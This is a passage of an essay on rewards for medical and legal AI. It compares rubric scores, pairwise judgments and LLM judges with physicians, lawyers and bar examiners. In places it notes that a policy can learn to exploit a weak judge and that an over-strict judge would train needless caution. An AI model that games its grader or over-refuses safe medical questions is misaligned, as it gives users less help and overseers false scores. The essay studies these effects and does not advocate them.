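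For the second column, researchers fitted a formula to each judge's own predictions, without using the true outcomes, and then used it in the judge's place. The formula usually did better than the judge because people, unlike a formula, weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. A reward model trained on physicians' comparisons might improve on a single physician for the same reason.

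Equal weights do well because the exact weights often matter little. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Rubric designers still need to worry about weights, though, because two sets of scores can correlate highly and differ greatly on rare answers. Suppose a rubric has twelve criteria, and answers meet each of them half the time, independently of one another. One answer in a hundred also contains a lethal error, for which a physician would deduct twelve points and an equal-weight rubric deducts one. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.85, even though the equal-weight rubric lowers an average answer with the lethal error only from 6 points to 5.

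Defenders of expert judgment have two replies to this literature. The first is that the researchers had measured outcomes, such as students' grades or patients' diagnoses, so they could fit a formula and check whether it did better than the experts. Usually nobody records what the woman on warfarin did after reading her answer. But a formula with equal weights needs no fitting, and Dawes suggests such formulas for precisely the cases where nobody can measure the outcome, which weakens this reply. He can't show that they work in those cases, though, without measuring the outcome.

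The other reply is that experts had chosen the variables. Dawes agrees, and explains the results by arguing that people are good at deciding what to look for and at coding what they see, but bad at combining it. His best example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Expert doctors examined the biopsies, coded a set of features in each, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did predict survival time.

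Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that combines a doctor's impression of a child, which may have no stated reason, with other clinical features. A doctor can largely rule out serious infection if none of four features is present: breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, diarrhoea in a child aged one to two and a half, and a gut feeling on the doctor's part. The rule catches 97 percent of serious infections and correctly clears 87 percent of the other children.

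For rewards, this evidence favours having physicians choose the criteria, and perhaps mark whether an answer meets them, while a program adds up the points. It does not support having a model both write the criteria and mark answers against them, because that removes experts from the part of the work they did well.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their account, intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory. They think it deserves trust only when the environment contains reliable cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback.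 Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus, formed since the 1990s, that expertise appears only under specifiable conditions.

These conditions explain much of the evidence for formulas. Many of the studies that Grove and colleagues collected involved outcomes that are hard to predict from any information available at the time. Formulas do better on these outcomes because they pick up weak cues and use them consistently, though they are often wrong too. People generally find strong cues when they exist and feedback is good. Formulas also do better on tasks so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention.

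Kahneman and Klein count medicine as a fairly predictable environment, but add that professionals tend to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An earlier review they draw on listed physicians and nurses among both the occupations with good expert performance and those with poor performance. A hospital nurse may learn within a day whether an infant had an infection, but a physician who grades written answers for a developer never learns what the reader did next. That physician may be excellent at judging whether an answer is medically correct, yet have had little chance to learn which wording leads a frightened patient to call an ambulance.

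Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Lawyers have a milder version of the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because of bad facts, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side, so lawyers learn only a little about what makes a brief good from whether they win or lose.

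Experts can't tell their good hunches from their bad ones by how sure they feel, because confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than on its quality. A developer deciding whose grades to trust should therefore look at the task and the grader's record on it, and give little weight to the grader's confidence.

Kahneman and Klein also set conditions for using formulas. They want confidence that the list of variables is adequate, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. A reward for open-ended medical advice does not easily meet most of these conditions, especially the last, because training is meant to change the answers that the formula scores. Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising any formula that replaces human judgment, but warn that supervisors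 tend to become less vigilant once it is in use.

### Lawyers who compared and lawyers who scored

The older studies compared experts with formulas. Yang and colleagues asked lawyers to judge the same kinds of documents both by scoring them against a rubric and by comparing them in pairs. The fifty-one lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and a company that supplies data for AI recruited the rest. The thirty tasks and their rubrics came from the legal AI company Harvey. Legal experts had written the rubrics, and other legal experts had reviewed them.

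To test which method was better, Yang and colleagues needed documents whose quality they knew independently of both methods. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write fifty versions of each document at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". For each level, they told it how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance to show. On each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, but never both. The lawyers produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons.

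The comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did. When Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task and ranked the three levels, the average correlation with the intended ranking was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. A single comparison favoured the better document 66.9 percent of the time, against 54.2 percent for a pair of rubric scores. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.92 minutes, while a rubric score took 4.73.

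The gap between 0.908 and 66.9 percent comes from pooling. Each pair of levels on each task received about seventeen comparisons. If every lawyer is independently right two times in three, a majority of seventeen will be right about 93 percent of the time. Any two lawyers agreed on the better level only 55.3 percent of the time, close to what such independent errors would produce. One lawyer's preference is therefore a noisy reward, but a reward model trained on many lawyers' preferences could be good. Pooling helps rubric scores less, because if the better document doesn't score higher on the rubric, adding lawyers will only make the scores more precise.

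These rubrics barely favoured the excellent document. On individual criteria that awarded points, an excellent and an intermediate document scored the same 75.4 percent of the time. The excellent one scored higher in 14.1 percent of cases and lower in 10.5 percent. Yang and colleagues checked 84 items from five of the rubrics and matched 67 of them to the six qualities in the prompt, mostly to completeness. If a rubric like this supplied the reward in GRPO, most of its criteria would cancel out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, and the rest would only slightly favour the better document.

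The better document was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs, so a program that always chose the longer document would have beaten every group of lawyers. The results therefore do not establish that the lawyers' comparisons captured tacit qualities that the rubrics missed.

| Who judged | Comparisons favouring the better document | Rubric scores favouring it |
|---|---|---|
| All lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
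| Lawyers with 4–7 years' experience | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| Lawyers with 20 years or more | 55.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by having the model rewrite the weaker document in each of 300 pairs to be longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged the pairs again, and their preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and only length changed, then half of this fall, 13.3 points, is how much length had added to the original preference. That is about 66 percent of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point lead over chance. The remaining 7 points are uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 13.2. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer memo can contain more useful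 analysis, and the rewritten documents may have improved as they grew.

The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities of a document together, which rarely happens in real work, where an associate's memo may be deep but imprecise. When Yang and colleagues mixed the levels within a document, GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons, 58 percent to 45 percent, but no lawyers judged the mixed documents.

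The differences between groups of lawyers don't fit the tacit-knowledge explanation well either. If comparisons help because they let lawyers use experience they can't put into words, the most experienced lawyers should gain the most. By the measure in the table they gained the least, 5 points compared with almost 19 for lawyers with four to seven years of practice. However, only seven lawyers had twenty years or more, and they may have been less impressed by length, in which case their good judgment would have been counted as error. All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tried also did better with comparisons, although they had no experience of practising law. Both people and models may find it easier to choose between two documents than to score one, or these particular rubrics may have suited the documents badly. Yang and colleagues regard tacit knowledge as one of these possible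 explanations, and their experiment can't separate them.

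## Automated graders compared with physicians

The lawyers in that experiment marked the criteria themselves. In a training run, an LLM judge marks them instead. Researchers usually validate such a judge with an agreement study, which measures how often its marks match physicians' marks on the same answers and criteria. Better studies have at least two physicians mark each answer, so that the judge can be compared with how often physicians agree with one another. A judge that agrees with physicians 75 percent of the time is poor if physicians agree with one another 95 percent of the time, but about as good as anyone could expect if they agree 75 percent of the time.

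An agreement study takes the rubric's criteria as given. If the rubric for the woman on warfarin has no criterion about doses, an answer that gives her ten times the right dose can earn identical marks from the physician and the judge, and this counts as agreement. The answers in these studies also tend to come from models that never trained against the judge, so the results are weak evidence of how well the judge would grade a policy that has learned to exploit it.

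### The base-rate trap

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the physician marks that come with HealthBench, 77 percent of which recorded the criterion as met. A program that always answers "met" therefore agrees with the physicians 77 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce the same agreement, so the program's kappa is 0, and its macro-F1 is only 0.435.

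*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) had this problem in the choice of a judge to evaluate an offline medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Five models marked 6,853 HealthBench items that physicians had already marked. On the items where the physicians agreed with one another, 85.2 percent of their marks were "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 85.2 percent of the time. Three of the five models agreed with them less often than that. The table gives each judge's percentage agreement with the physicians on these items. The kappas can be calculated from the other columns. The gap is how much more often, in percentage points, a judge answers "met" when the physicians did than when they didn't.

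| Judge | All items | Physicians: "met" | Physicians: "not met" | Kappa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7 | 96.3 | 44.6 | 0.48 | 40.9 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4 | 92.9 | 55.3 | 0.49 | 48.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 | 0.42 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1 | 80.7 | 69.5 | 0.38 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 81.9 | 0.32 | 52.0 |

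Llama-4 Maverick has the highest overall agreement, Nemotron has the highest kappa, and GPT-5 narrowly has the widest gap. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b partly because anyone can run it and partly because its overall share of "met" marks was closest to the physicians' 77 percent. Its share was 3.8 points below the physicians', while GPT-5's was almost 19 points below.

The gap is probably the best guide for training because it measures how much the expected mark rises when an answer goes from failing a criterion to meeting it. GPT-5's harshness does less harm than its overall agreement suggests, since GRPO cancels any severity that applies equally to all answers. Maverick gives credit for 55 percent of the criteria that physicians agreed the answer had failed, so a policy gains less by meeting them. This reasoning assumes that a judge's errors are random and don't favour, say, long answers.

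### Graders since HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. The model agreed with physicians between 55 and 75 percent of the time, the same range as physicians with one another. GPT-4.1 could therefore predict a physician's mark about as well as another physician could.

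A small model can reach this level. On the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B scored a macro-F1 of 0.782 against one group of physicians and 0.771 against another, on 82,500 decisions. The questions and criteria differ from HealthBench's, so these scores don't show that it is a better judge than GPT-4.1.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more recent models on 406 HealthBench items. Physicians had marked 53.7 percent of these as met, so the base-rate problem nearly disappears. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the physicians on 79.6 percent of the items (kappa 0.59), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4 percent (0.53) and GPT-5.6 Luna on 70.4 percent (0.42). Like GPT-5, Luna was stricter than the physicians, marking as unmet 40 percent of the criteria they considered met.

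Rao and Callison-Burch estimated how well a physician would do on the same items by comparing each physician's mark with the other physicians' marks. Agreement was 98.1 percent, but they reject this figure as an artefact because they had dropped tied items before drawing the sample, so the 356 items with exactly two physicians were bound to be unanimous. On the other 50 items, which had three or more physicians, agreement was 87.3 percent, with a kappa of 0.75. The LLM judges and one specialised classifier scored between 73.0 and 84.1 percent on those 50 items. A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, scored between 89.7 and 91.3 percent, depending on how the researchers phrased the question. The 95 percent interval for the physicians' agreement is 79.7 to 93.3 percent, so 50 items are too few to establish that any of these programs is better or worse than a physician.

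LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding a second one. On the HealthBench items where the Decider was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges repeated its answer 44.4 percent of the time, compared with the 24.8 percent expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels can increase agreement among judges without improving their accuracy.

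### What physicians disagree about

HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. Two physicians marking at random, each answering "met" 77 percent of the time, would disagree on 35.4 percent. The kappa between physicians is therefore only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the marks among its sources. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4 percent, so little of the variation comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Excluding the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disputes by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent, because some criteria are harder to meet. The remaining 81.8 percent came from the individual case.

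That last figure overstates the disagreement, because some answers meet a criterion that others fail. Given the rate of disputes, roughly 20 of the 81.8 points come from differences between answers that physicians agree exist, and roughly 60 come from physicians disagreeing about the same answer for reasons specific to that answer.

Missing information is the clearest of those reasons. If a parent asks about paracetamol without giving the child's weight, one physician may accept the usual advice and another may insist on asking. A separate panel of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The grading physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases where the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.2 percent where nothing was uncertain and 13.4 percent where the uncertainty lay in medicine itself. However,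 these labels explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Some of it may arise because physicians judge the same case differently on different occasions. This can't be measured here because no physician marked the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looking again at a borderline breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

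A single physician's grade is therefore a noisy standard. Even a grader that matched the physicians whenever they agreed would match a randomly chosen physician only about 89 percent of the time, because on disputed cases it would agree with that physician about half the time. Looking for an especially reliable physician would help little, because differences between individual physicians account for only 2.4 percent of the variation. Asking several physicians about each answer, and giving them the missing facts, should help more.

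The standard also changes from one country to another, so a judge that agrees perfectly with an American physician about a criterion could still give the wrong reward in Japan. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians independently marked 911 items and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.51. When a judge used criteria that had only been translated, its verdicts differed from those under the adapted criteria 17.7 percent of the time, compared with 7.3 percent when it repeated the same marking. In one example, translating a criterion about cough syrup and substituting a Japanese product would have penalised a true statement about that product's ingredients.

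### Errors planted in good answers

Researchers can avoid arguments over the right mark by putting a known error into a good answer and checking whether the score falls. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Rubrics Fail*, using answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. A second model inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, a drug the patient must not take, or advice to wait despite chest pain. A judge then scored both versions against the same rubric. The scores often stayed the same, and in one example the judge could not distinguish a safe answer from a copy that multiplied a dose by a hundred. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, examined 117 of the pairs and concluded in 80.3 percent of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

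The rubrics are the main problem here. They worked best when a criterion named the relevant fact, and worst when their writers hadn't anticipated the error. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, Farrow and colleagues used very detailed rubrics, in which 79 percent of the criteria checked specific facts. For the hardest errors, removing those criteria increased the share of pairs in which the two answers tied from 3.6 percent to 39 percent. Under GRPO, training does nothing to discourage the error when the answers tie. Adding criteria for known kinds of error and checking claims against retrieved sources both improved detection, but both methods also flagged some of the original answers.

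A judge that works without a list of facts has the opposite weakness, in that it often misses omissions. In three published audits of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from the audio of consultations, omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested eight ways of asking a judge to assess them. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, the figure was 50 to 63 percent, where 50 percent is chance. When the missing fact was critical, the best of the eight methods reached only 68 percent.

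Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, both those with omissions and those that were complete. Having it first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better. One version of this method caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones. Most of these tests used a single model with its reasoning switched off, though a model from a second company showed the same imbalance. Physicians may not show this imbalance. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, which Fox and colleagues cite, reviewing physicians caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements.

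With a rubric, a grader looks for omissions by checking whether specific items are present, such as "advises a clotting test within a few days". This can catch the omissions the rubric's author thought of but tends to miss unexpected additions. A judge comparing the note with its source catches additions but tends to miss omissions, so using both should cover more than either alone.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in correct runs by AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record. Six LLM judges examined the 416 faulty runs and the correct originals. A judge that saw only the agent's final answer could not detect an error that left the answer unchanged, and it also flagged 56 percent of the correct runs. Judges that saw every step and every reply from the record flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more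 often than correct ones.

The judges still missed some dangerous errors. MedGemma, a model that Google adapted for medicine, failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. All the judges did poorly when an agent misreported a value from the record, detecting only 49 percent of these cases on average. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for runs that a judge had called safe, and in nine of them the judge had noted that the reported value contradicted the record.

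The benchmark's own grader, a fixed program like those that supply verifiable rewards, accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory test before placing an order. Its rules checked only the order. A stricter program caught all 38 but missed every wrong drug or test code. Together, the stricter program and a majority vote of the judges caught 97 percent of all the errors. Ghafouri used rules, not clinicians, to assign each error's severity, and real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

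### Replacing a panel of experts

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) asked what would change if a language model judge replaced the clinical experts at a German university hospital, in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. The experts had already assessed summaries of radiology, pathology and surgical reports, summaries of nursing notes, discharge summaries, and letters to cancer patients. Pakull and colleagues tested six open models and kept the one that best matched the experts on each type of task.

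On the report and nursing summaries, the judge chose a different rating from the experts in 57.2 percent of decisions. It rated the report summaries as more accurate and more succinct than the experts did, but less thorough. If such a judge supplied the reward, training would do little to correct a policy's inaccuracies. When the judge compared two discharge summaries, its verdict differed from the experts' in 41.7 percent of cases. The experts preferred the human-written summary 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 66.3 percent for the judge.

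On the letters to cancer patients, the judge missed 10 percent of the errors that experts rated major or critical (95 percent interval, 5 to 18 percent). It missed so few only because it raised many false alarms. MedGemma, given the same instructions, missed 87 percent.

Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges departed furthest from the experts on items where the experts were unanimous, which are the items with the clearest right answer. This is partly due to their measure, which compares the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of the experts' and heavily penalises any departure from unanimity. The judges' average error in rating points was slightly smaller on these items than on the others.

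Automated judges can also flag too many answers as unsafe. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge and three physicians labelled 120 medical answers as safe or unsafe. The physicians' majority vote labelled eight (6.7 percent) unsafe. The judge flagged 44 percent, including all eight and about 45 that the physicians considered safe. A policy trained on the judge's labels would learn to be more cautious than physicians think necessary. The physicians' labels also needed checking. On a second set of 90 answers, one physician called 87.8 percent unsafe, compared with 5.8 percent of the first set, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of them. The researchers discarded that physician's labels.

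### A deployed assistant and urgent cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, an assistant for the general public, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published the following month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. Three physicians had independently assigned each case to one of four levels of urgency. The assistant rated 52 percent of the emergencies as less urgent than the physicians did. According to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, it rated 65 percent of the non-urgent cases as more urgent than they did, but did well on the two levels in between.

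The emergencies ChatGPT underrated included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, and impending respiratory failure. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), it recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions. In cases that played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high.

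This study tested an assistant's advice, not a grader, and it can't show which part of the training caused the errors. It does show why developers should check the extreme levels separately, because an average over all four would have made the assistant look moderately good. Clinicians can also help without reading every answer. Once the three physicians had set the levels for 60 cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues could score 960 responses against those levels.

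### Where judges match clinicians

Some LLM judges closely reproduce clinicians' assessments. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes one that scored summaries of patients' records on nine qualities. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the median difference between their scores was zero. It took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes.

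An agreement score can be high even when many individual ratings differ. Pakull and colleagues measured agreement of up to 0.87 between judges and experts on the report summaries, even though their chosen judge gave a different rating from the experts more than half the time on the report and nursing summaries together. Their measure squares each error, so on a five-point scale a rating that is one point off counts a sixteenth as much as one that is four points off. This weighting is reasonable for ranking systems by their average scores, but less reassuring for GRPO, which can magnify small differences between answers to the same question.

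Borgohain and Mariathas cite another success, in which a jury of several language models agreed with clinicians slightly better (0.47) than clinicians agreed with one another (0.43). They attribute this to the jury's consistency rather than to better judgment. Consistency is still useful in a reward, just as it helped a formula imitating a judge do better than the judge in Dawes's comparisons.

The most convincing success comes from the Mayo Clinic. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Two physicians independently sorted 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients into four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's remit and whether the assistant had responded properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third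 physician if necessary. The judge's classification matched the physicians' 93.1 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

The high base rate of correct responses doesn't explain this result. The physicians considered 72.2 percent of the responses correct, so a judge that always answered "correct" would have agreed with them that often. This judge accepted 94.6 percent of the correct responses and 9.8 percent of the incorrect ones (35 of 357), a gap of almost 85 points on the measure used for Ren's judges.

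Several conditions made the judge's task easier than grading open-ended medical advice. The questions covered a narrow area of care, and the judge received approved clinical guidance with each response. Its instructions followed the physicians' decision rules, including how to handle borderline questions about wounds or medication. Before the real test, two physicians put 132 simulated questions to the assistant, and the team revised the judge's instructions wherever its classifications differed from the physicians'. The physicians had supplied nearly everything the judge needed to assess a response, although they no longer had to read every one.

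## Automated graders compared with lawyers and examiners

The Mayo Clinic's judge had to sort each exchange into one of four categories, using rules from physicians. Legal answers are often harder to grade because two lawyers can reach opposite conclusions and both deserve high marks. Most of the evidence on automated grading in law comes from exams, where examiners have already graded long written answers.

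German courts have developed detailed rules for this kind of grading, since failing a state law exam can keep a person out of the profession. As Nagl explains in *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and programs grade written legal answers, an examiner must not mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. A weakly argued solution may still get fewer points. An examiner also must not count one error twice, so if a candidate reasons correctly from an early mistake, the later steps contain only a follow-on error and must not lose points for it. Other errors are so serious that a single one should fail the whole script. Examiners disagree about which errors these are, so some German writers on grading want every marking scheme to define them in advance.

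A reward for legal advice needs similar rules, since clients' questions raise the same problems.

### A defensible answer and a fixed list of points

Nagl describes an exam in which the answer to question A determines whether question B arises. A is worth four points and B is worth six. Suppose the exam asks what a buyer can claim after a late delivery. Question A is whether the parties' emails formed a contract, and question B is how much the buyer can claim for the breach. The examiner's solution finds a contract, but one candidate argues, with good reasons, that the emails left too much open to form one. She stops there, because without a contract there can be no breach.

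| Answer | Points from a fixed list | What the German rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a contract and works out the claim correctly | 10 | Full marks |
| Argues defensibly that there was no contract, and stops | 4 at most | No deduction for leaving out step B |
| Denies the contract because of a plain legal mistake, and stops | 0 | A deduction for the mistake, but no second one for its consequences |

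The second candidate gets four points only if the list rewards good arguments on question A. If it rewards the conclusion "there was a contract", she gets nothing. Leaving step B out of her total doesn't solve the problem, because she could then get a perfect score of four out of four for a much shorter answer. The examiner has to decide how an answer on this path can earn a comparable number of points. The exam may also ask what would follow if there were a contract, in which case step B counts as usual.

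GRPO would make the unfairness worse. Suppose a policy writes eight answers. Six follow the examiner's solution and score 10, while two argue the other defensible position and score 4. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, those two get an advantage of −1.73, the same as if they had scored 0. Training would then discourage a defensible legal position as strongly as a clearly wrong answer.

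Nagl proposes giving credit for arguments rather than conclusions, writing a separate list for each defensible path, and sending answers on unforeseen paths to the examiner. This requires a lawyer either to foresee the alternative or to read the answer. The closest evidence on how LLM judges handle alternatives comes from *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German exam cases that Nagl helped build. Its instructions restrict the LLM judge to the case, the student's answer and one reference solution. The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human reviewers, but it differed from them most on presentation and on conclusions reached by a different route from the reference. By October 2026, Nagl had found no study that deliberately tested how automated graders of legal answers score defensible alternatives or follow-on errors.

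### The Polish appeals exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to write a reasoned judgment on a set of facts. To pass, they need 50 of 100 points and no cardinal error, which is an error basic enough to fail the judgment by itself. The official examining committee failed all three models.

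Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, grade the same judgments. They gave it the committee's criteria, the maximum points for each, and a twelve-point summary of the correct analysis. The table lists the committee's score first and GPT-4o's second. Bielik is a small Polish model.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
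| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logical flow (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The graders disagreed most about the law. The committee found that Claude's judgment cited articles that do not exist, while GPT-4o described the judgment's provisions as "not fully elaborated, though correctly referenced". The printed prompt contains neither the statute nor the facts of the case, so GPT-4o could check citations only against the summary and its memory.

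GPT-4o did find an important mistake in the judgment Bielik wrote, but it underrated how serious the mistake was. According to the summary, the deciding provision was Article 107(2), under which the public body should have asked the bidder for missing documents. Bielik relied instead on Article 107(3), which concerns documents that a bidder may not add later. GPT-4o pointed out that this was the wrong paragraph, called the error "a minor discrepancy" and deducted two points out of thirty.

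Fluent legal prose may explain part of the inflation. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments looked formally correct at first glance, even to the committee, and that the faults in the reasoning emerged on closer reading.

Under GRPO, most of this inflation would cancel out. If the three judgments were a group of answers to one question, the committee's totals would give advantages of +0.97 to GPT-4.1, +0.40 to Claude and −1.38 to Bielik. GPT-4o's totals would give +0.16 to GPT-4.1, +1.14 to Claude and −1.30 to Bielik. Both sets of totals would train the policy away from Bielik's judgment, but GPT-4o's would most strongly reinforce Claude's, which has the invented articles.

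The experiment covered one case, with three judgments and a single LLM judge that is now old. The committee knew that programs had written the judgments, although its members said this hadn't influenced them. The prompt didn't mention that a cardinal error means failure. A newer LLM judge given the statute and that rule might have done much better, but the experiment shows that a good rubric and the correct solution can be insufficient.

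### Seeing the same error and weighing it differently

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among LLM judges grading the Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same fifteen answers, using the question, the full grading regulation and a model answer. Under the regulation, the score depends on both the conclusion and the reasoning. A correct conclusion earns at most 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. The regulation does not specify how to score a correct conclusion when the candidate fails to cite the decisive section of the code.

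Three answers to a question about an outsider who had dealt with a company in good faith cited the general rule but not the exception for good faith. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The strict examiner wasn't much harsher on the other twelve answers, averaging 5.5 points compared with 6.3 and 6.1 for the other two.

Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of at least 5, and three averaged between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, which averaged 2.33, came near the strict examiner's scores, and none consistently matched them. The researchers closely studied the explanations of three leading judges. All three judges identified the missing section but gave it less weight than the examiner did.

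The strict view is reasonable because a lawyer who omits the exception has not shown why the conclusion is right, and the next client's case may depend on it. A developer who chooses the LLM judge that agrees best with a panel's average will tend to exclude that view, and adding more judges won't restore it. Someone with authority over the standard has to decide how serious the omission is and write the decision into the rubric.

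The study also shows how agreement among LLM judges can mislead. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for several graders, the three leading judges scored 0.77 and the examiners 0.36. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. The judges appeared more consistent mostly because they took the same side in a single disagreement. That disagreement was about how to grade one kind of answer, so the study doesn't test whether an LLM judge would accept a candidate's alternative solution.

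Lawyers and LLM judges can also disagree about which of two good systems is better. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) used fifty questions from a Facebook group where people in Bangladesh ask for legal help. Four models answered them in Bengali. Lawyers and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers for factual accuracy, completeness, conciseness and clarity.

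The lawyers gave GPT-4.1 Mini an average of 4.25 out of 5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.96. Aftahee and colleagues compared the scores question by question and found that a difference this consistent would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. The LLM judge scored Gemini higher, at 3.77 to GPT-4.1 Mini's 3.61, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.355). The disagreement was especially large on clarity, where the lawyers gave GPT-4.1 Mini 4.58 and Gemini 4.18, while the judge gave them 4.50 and 4.65. Google made both the judge and Gemini, but the experiment can't establish whether that influenced the scores.

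The evidence for the lawyers' preference is weaker than the first test suggests. A second test, which compared all four models and corrected for multiple comparisons, showed no significant difference between the lawyers' scores for the top two (p = 0.15). The lawyers and the judge agreed on which two models were best, so the judge would still have been useful for rejecting the weaker two.

### Counting shared words

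A cheaper option is to have a program compare an answer with a lawyer's reference text. ROUGE, a common measure, counts the words and phrases the two texts share, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare their words by meaning. Either could supply a reward without an LLM judge.

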